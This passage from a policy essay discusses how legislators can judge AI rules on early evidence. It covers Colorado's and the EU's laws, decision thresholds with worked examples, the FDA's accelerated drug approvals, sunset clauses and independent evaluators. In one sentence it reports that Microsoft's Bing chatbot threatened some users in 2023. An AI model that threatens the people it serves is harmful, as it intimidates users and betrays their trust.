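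The delays in Colorado and the EU seem reasonable because the rules were not ready, even though businesses also wanted the delays. Colorado's decision to drop the duty of care looks more like a concession made to reach agreement. Nobody had evidence that the duty would fail, and the task force had listed the duty among the disputes it could not resolve. Minutes or drafts from the working group could show otherwise, but the group met in private.

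### What a rejected applicant can do

When Gaikwad and colleagues assessed North Carolina, they asked whether an affected person can get notice, challenge a decision and have it corrected. The same test works for Colorado's laws. It draws on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between *niti*, the rules and institutions a government sets up, and *nyaya*, what those institutions deliver to people. Gaikwad and colleagues turn this distinction into four questions about any law or plan, and the table applies them to Colorado's two laws.

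| Question | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | People about whom high-risk systems help make important decisions | Much the same group, with employees and job applicants named |
| What harm is tracked? | Discrimination, through yearly checks and reports to the attorney general | None directly |
| Where can a person complain? | To the deployer, with human review if technically feasible | To the deployer, with human review if "commercially reasonable" |
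| Who has authority to correct it? | The deployer; the attorney general can enforce | A trained reviewer who can override the decision; the attorney general can enforce |

The first two questions are about what the state can learn, and the last two are about what an affected person can do. North Carolina started with the first two. Colorado's rewrite did almost the opposite. It kept people's rights to challenge decisions, but the state lost most of the information it would have received about discrimination.

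Those rights have limits. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a business can give advance notice through a prominent public posting or link, and people can correct false data about themselves but not a prediction or score. But after an unfavourable decision, the business must explain the software's role to the person within 30 days. This explanation should work better than New York City's hiring law, under which trained searchers rarely found the notices.

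Individual rights are also poorly suited to finding discrimination. A woman rejected by hiring software can ask a person to reconsider her application, but she cannot see whether the software selects men more often than women. Detecting that requires data on many applicants, which the audits and yearly checks that Colorado dropped could have supplied.

Gaikwad and colleagues also show how to make a judgement about an unfinished policy testable. In its plan, North Carolina commits to giving the public a way to comment on state AI by December 2026 and to disclosing AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027. If the state is building protections in stages, the feedback process should specify who receives a concern and what that office can do about it, and the disclosures should explain how to appeal. If officials are putting the matter off, they will restate their commitments when those dates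 arrive. A third possibility is that they will cite the plan itself as proof that people are already protected.

### Will the reviews have data?

Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a schedule for evaluating the Act. The Commission must review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. By 2 August 2028, it must evaluate its AI Office and report on whether to add new high-risk areas, extend the transparency rules or strengthen supervision. It must report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and assess enforcement by 2 August 2031.

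The delay leaves the earlier reviews with little data, because much of it would come from duties under the high-risk rules, such as registering systems in an EU database, monitoring them in use and reporting serious incidents. If these duties start in December 2027, the 2028 report will have eight months of data on stand-alone systems and the 2029 report will have 20 months. Both periods include the time companies need to learn the rules.

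Article 112 also requires the Commission to pay particular attention in the 2028 report to authorities' resources, penalties, standards and the number of companies entering the market. These are measures of feasibility and cost. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure, before the rules start, how often high-risk systems harm people, so reviewers may have no baseline for judging whether harm has fallen.

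Colorado will collect even less information. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement cases the office has filed and completed, and how many companies it gave a chance to fix a violation. This duty expires on 1 January 2030, so legislators will receive only two reports.

None of those figures will show whether human review changes decisions. Businesses must keep compliance records for three years, so legislators could require a sample of businesses to report how many people they turned down, how many asked for a review and how many decisions the reviewers reversed. Suppose a lender rejects 10,000 people, 200 ask for a review, and reviewers reverse 60 of the decisions. This would show that the right to a review helped 60 people, but not how many of the 9,800 who didn't ask for one were wrongly rejected. To estimate that, the lender could have the same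 reviewers re-examine a few hundred of those 9,800 decisions, chosen at random.

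## How much early evidence is needed to continue, expand or stop

Evidence can be strong enough to justify continuing a policy but too weak to justify expanding it. Even with good data on human reviews, Colorado's legislators would have to decide whether the right to a review is worth keeping. That depends on what the reviews cost, how much good they do, and how confident legislators are that they work.

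### Two thresholds

Suppose, for illustration, that continuing a policy costs 10 units and yields 40 if the policy works. Expanding it costs 60 and yields 100 if it works, and stopping costs and yields nothing. If *p* is the chance that the policy works, the expected values are:

- *stopping: 0*
- *continuing: 40p − 10*
- *expanding: 100p − 60*

Continuing is better than stopping when *p* is above 25%. Expanding is better than continuing only when *p* is above about 83%, because it costs 50 more and yields only 60 more. Expanding is better than stopping from 60% upwards, so a minister who compares only those two options will expand when *p* is between 60% and about 83%, even though continuing would be better.

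An official who initially puts the chance that the policy works at 40% should continue it, because continuing has an expected gain of 6 units and expanding has an expected loss of 20. She then checks an early indicator that gives a favorable result 80% of the time if the policy works and 40% of the time if it does not. A favorable result has a likelihood ratio of 2, and an unfavorable result has a ratio of one-third.

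| Independent results | Confidence that the policy works | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 40% | Continue |
| One bad | 18% | Stop |
| One good | 57% | Continue |
| Two good | 73% | Continue |
| Three good | 84% | Expand |

One bad result is enough to stop the policy, but expanding it takes three good ones. Even then the choice is close, since at 84% expanding is worth 24.2 units and continuing is worth 23.7.

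### What an indicator is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. Without the indicator, the official continues and expects 6 units. With it, she has a 56% chance of good news, in which case she continues and expects 12.9 units, and a 44% chance of bad news, in which case she stops and gets nothing. Her expected value with the indicator is 0.56 × 12.9, or about 7.2 units, so the indicator is worth about 1.2 units. If collecting it costs more than that, she should decide without it.

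If she knew for certain whether the policy works, she would expand it if it does, gaining 40 units, and stop it if it does not. With a 40% chance that it works, she would gain 16 units on average, compared with 6 without that knowledge. Certainty is therefore worth 10 units, and even a perfect study of this policy could not justify a larger budget than that.

Information that cannot change a decision is worth nothing to the person deciding. An official who starts out 60% confident that the policy works would be 75% confident after good news and 33% confident after bad news, and would continue either way. The indicator also loses its value if companies learn to game it. If a useless policy produced good news 60% of the time instead of 40%, bad news would lower the first official's confidence to 25%, where continuing and stopping are equally good. The indicator would then not help her on its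 own, though she might still want it as one of several.

### What moves the thresholds

A policy that fails may do harm as well as waste money. Let *B* be the benefit if the policy works, *C* its cost and *H* the harm it does if it fails. Continuing then beats stopping if:

*p > (C + H) ÷ (B + H)*

The table shows how this and two other complications would change the example.

| Complication | Continue instead of stopping above | Expand instead of continuing above |
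|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 83% |
| A failed policy does harm (20 if continued, 50 if expanded) | 50% | 89% |
| Undoing a failed expansion costs 20 | 25% | 88% |
| Stopping a policy that works means paying 20 to restart it | 17% | 83% |

If a failed policy does harm, the official who starts at 40% should stop unless the early indicator is favorable. In this case, the indicator is worth 2.4 units, twice as much as before.

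If a failed expansion is expensive to undo, three good results no longer justify expanding, but four do, because they raise confidence to 91%. Even without that expense, an irreversible expansion prevents the official from acting on later evidence. After three good results, when confidence is 84%, waiting for a fourth result would raise the expected value from 24.2 to 27.3, so the official should expand at once only if the delay would reduce the expected value by more than about 3 units.

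Restart costs, by contrast, raise the amount of evidence needed to stop a policy. If rebuilding a useful policy would cost 20, one bad result, which leaves confidence at 18%, is not enough to justify stopping. Evidence Action faced the opposite situation in Bangladesh, where it would have had to find a new partner and rebuild in order to continue.

Correlation between indicators makes the thresholds harder to reach without changing them. If three good results all come from the same company's self-reporting, they may provide no more evidence than one, which leaves confidence at 57%. If there is an even chance that the second and third results only repeat the first, confidence rises to 65%, still far below the threshold for expansion.

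The formula also helps explain why people who worry about catastrophes are willing to act on weak evidence. If a policy costs 10 units and would prevent 1,000 units of harm, it is worth continuing at any confidence above 1%. Someone who demands 95% confidence treats the cost as if it were 95% of the benefit. But if the policy could also cause 1,000 units of harm, the threshold is about 50%, and it stays there if both harms grow equally. Anthropic makes this kind of argument against pausing alone, saying that a pause could put less careful companies in the lead. High stakes are therefore a reason to act early only when the policy itself is unlikely to do great harm.

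### Medicines approved on early evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been making such decisions since 1992 through its accelerated approval programme. The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), covers drugs for serious or life-threatening illnesses that offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The FDA may approve such a drug if it improves a surrogate outcome that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial, and if the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw approval.

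Ian Liu and colleagues followed 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit*, a 2024 summary by the American Association for Cancer Research, reports that 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years. Seven drugs were still in trials, and about half of the rest had shown a benefit.

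The FDA nevertheless gave 63% of the drugs regular approval and withdrew only 22%, partly because it often accepts another surrogate as confirmation. Of the 48 drugs approved from 2013 to 2023 that later gained regular approval, only 40% did so because patients lived longer. Another 44% did so because patients went longer before their cancer grew or they died, and most of the rest because tumours shrank.

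The overall value of early approval depends on how much the successful drugs helped. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, gained some 76,000 years of life in total from getting 90 such treatments before their trials were complete. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, while 17% of patients received treatments whose approval the FDA later withdrew. Requiring survival data first would have spared many patients a useless drug, but it would also have delayed the three most beneficial approvals.

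Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. That is well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. The estimate may somewhat understate the programme's value, because it counts treatments with no survival data as adding no extra life. The cost per year of life gained also varied widely, from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

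### Slow withdrawals

Much of the cost came from drugs that stayed on the market too long. For breast cancer, Naci and colleagues found that treatments that extended life kept their provisional status for an average of 16 months, while treatments that didn't extend life kept it for 36 months, so more patients received them. If early access had ended after 17 months, the typical length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life gained would have fallen by about a third.

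A late trial can itself be a warning about a drug. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that, among 102 cancer treatments that eventually gained regular approval, those with the greatest benefit tended to finish their trials soonest. The manufacturer of a mediocre drug has less reason to hurry, since it can sell the drug in the meantime. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals up to 2021 still had incomplete trials in May 2022, and 35 of these had missed their original deadline. Over four years, public insurers had spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials.

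Even a failed trial did not always lead to a quick withdrawal. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit, and the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later, and the drug remained legal to sell until 6 April 2023 (Indian Health Service, 2023). According to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*, the FDA took more than four times as long to withdraw Makena as to approve it.

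Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the study period. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to be withdrawn by 2024. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, which covers 1992 to 2022, reports a median time to withdrawal of 3.8 years.

Congress reformed the programme on 29 December 2022, according to Cooley's *FDORA Changes to the FDA Accelerated Approval Program* (2023). The FDA must now set the conditions for the confirmatory trial by the date of approval, and BioCentury's *Year-end spending bill* (2022) notes that the agency may require the trial to be under way by then. Manufacturers must report their progress every six months, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The FDA can also use a faster procedure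 to withdraw a drug if the trial fails or the manufacturer does not pursue it diligently.

The FDA has continued to withdraw approvals since the reform. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the agency withdrew one approval of a lung cancer drug, after a trial failed to show that patients lived longer, but kept its approval for a different use that had separate evidence. One withdrawal does not show that the reform has made the process faster, and the FDA still struggles to get companies to finish other kinds of follow-up study. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the agency approved in 2021 on condition that the manufacturer study its safety. By the autumn of 2025, the study had enrolled 21 of its planned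 300 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug.

Accelerated approval still has an advantage over a permanent decision based on the same early evidence. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on surrogates. A provisional approval requires someone to check whether the surrogate predicted a real benefit. An AI policy could be provisional too, but no trial can confirm that it prevents catastrophes. Legislators would have to choose another test, such as whether independent testers can still get past the safeguards after two years.

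### Evidence first or rules first?

People who work on AI policy disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it adopts a rule. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that California's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a technology investor, wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If legislators misjudge that risk, they may burden companies with rules that protect nobody and are hard to repeal.

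Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues took a more qualified position the same year. They wrote that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They also want policy to produce better evidence, by encouraging developers to test models before release, making them disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release, and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith. They favour agreeing in advance how to respond to particular findings, because people who disagree about when a danger will appear may still agree on what to do if it does.

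Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that a high standard of evidence favours inaction because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

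The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that a particular request for evidence is insincere. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should have known about these ties, but the argument has to be judged separately from them. Bommasani and colleagues listed such ties when they restated their case in 2025.

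*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* bases its main proposal on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers go about it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They see it as the reason to adopt process rules. They list 15 goals, including outside risk assessments, reports on how people use models after release, records of computing power, and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of these and the United States one.

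They answer the complaint that 15 requirements would burden developers by arguing that process rules usually cost far less than substantive ones, and that leading developers had already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. They also respond to the fear that reporting will lead to stricter regulation, saying this would happen only if policymakers concluded from the reports that it was needed.

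The second reply is better than the first. Process rules are often cheap, but their benefit depends on whether anyone can use the information they produce. New York City's hiring law, for example, produced few audits, and those were of little use to applicants. Process rules can also become entrenched, as when two other states adopted California's untested definition of a critical safety incident. In the worked example, a rule that produced the first indicator would be justified if it cost less than 1.2 units, but not if it cost 2. Before adopting a reporting rule, legislators should be able to name a plausible report that would change a decision, and say who would make that decision.

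The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Both would adopt disclosure rules now and ask for more evidence before adopting heavier ones. They differ over what to do in the meantime about heavier measures, such as stopping a developer from releasing a model. A higher threshold for evidence makes sense when a measure is expensive, hard to reverse or likely to backfire. But waiting can also have irreversible effects. If a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model while legislators wait for proof, nobody can recall them.

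A standard that accepts only observed harm as evidence cannot be met in time to prevent the first catastrophe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also counts as evidence modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Legislators can demand strong evidence of this kind without waiting for people to be hurt.

### Stopping criteria written in advance

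If officials choose the criteria for success after seeing the results, they can nearly always find a good result to report. Suppose a useless policy has a 40% chance of a good result on each of several independent measures. If officials choose three measures beforehand, the chance that all three show good results is 6.4%. If they look at six measures and report the best three, the chance rises to 46%.

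Drug regulators face this temptation too. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* examined 24 approvals and raised concerns about three. For two of these, the FDA had considered analyses that were not in the manufacturer's original plan. Two of the three drugs are now off the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is running late.

A useful criterion includes a number, a date and a consequence. Evidence Action promised to close programmes with no impact but didn't set a number. It could have calculated beforehand the smallest rise in migration that would justify the cost of the loans. A criterion should also cover missing data, so that nobody can avoid a bad result by failing to collect the data.

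Criteria are less reliable when the organisation that applies them also stands to lose from applying them. Outsiders get little assurance from a promise that the organisation can rewrite, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Legislators can also rewrite their criteria, but they usually have to do so in public.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The drug Makena, by contrast, stayed on sale while the FDA and the manufacturer argued, because its approval continued by default. If the approval had expired automatically without a successful trial, the manufacturer would have wanted a quick result.

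Expiry dates work well for permissions because a company that wants to keep its permission will produce the evidence needed to renew it. A government could, for example, let a developer offer a risky model to approved customers for a year, and renew the permission only if independent tests showed that the safeguards had held. But if a restriction, such as a safety rule, lapses unless someone proves that it works, the companies it binds have a reason to withhold the evidence. A legislature could avoid this by extending the rule automatically whenever companies have not supplied the data needed to judge it.

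If a law expires before evaluators have useful data, legislators must decide whether to renew it based on little more than first impressions. The EU's 2028 review, for example, would come too early for legislators to decide whether to keep the high-risk rules. Companies may also put off investing in compliance if they expect a rule to expire, which would make the rule look less effective than it could be. Colorado's sunset clause oddly ends the attorney general's yearly reports but leaves the law in force.

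### Staged expansion

Officials can also expand a policy a little at a time, which limits the loss if it fails and can produce better evidence than the indicators they already have. In the worked example, an official with two good results is 73% confident that the policy works. Expanding everywhere would be worth 6.4 units less than continuing, so a trial expansion a tenth of the size would be worth about 0.64 units less. If the trial included a fair comparison group, it might give a good result 90% of the time if the policy works and only 10% of the time if it doesn't. Knowing that result would be worth about 5.5 units, more than eight times the loss from running the trial.

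A trial is a fair test only if its conditions resemble those of the full policy, which was not the case in the early migration trials in Bangladesh. A government testing an AI audit scheme should therefore use the ordinary auditors who would later run it and include developers that did not volunteer.

Introducing an AI safety law region by region would reveal little about its effects, because developers sell the same models everywhere. A legislature could instead introduce the duties in stages, starting with incident reports. It could add outside audits if the reports reveal problems the developers missed, and limit releases only if auditors find dangers that developers will not fix. It could also apply a law first to a random selection of the many businesses that use hiring or lending software.

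### Independent evaluators

All these devices depend on someone reporting the results honestly. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence that people cite in public comments on US federal AI policy. It describes the danger of information capture, in which regulated companies gain control of decisions by submitting large amounts of technically complex material. It also distinguishes issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the options towards the policy they prefer, from honest brokers, who use it to widen the options that officials consider.

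An evaluator needs to be an honest broker in this sense, which is difficult if its access or income depends on the organisation it is judging. Anthropic, for example, had the right to veto METR's review. A law could guarantee evaluators access to records, fund them from public money or a general levy on developers, and let them publish without the developer's consent, with redactions only for details that would help an attacker.

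Even an independent evaluator has to make value judgements to recommend whether a policy should continue. The evaluator can estimate how likely each result would be if the policy worked and if it did not, but elected officials should decide how much a prevented death is worth and how much inconvenience or lost innovation is acceptable in return. If the evaluator reports only that a policy "should continue", nobody can tell whether the recommendation came from the evidence or from the evaluator's own values.
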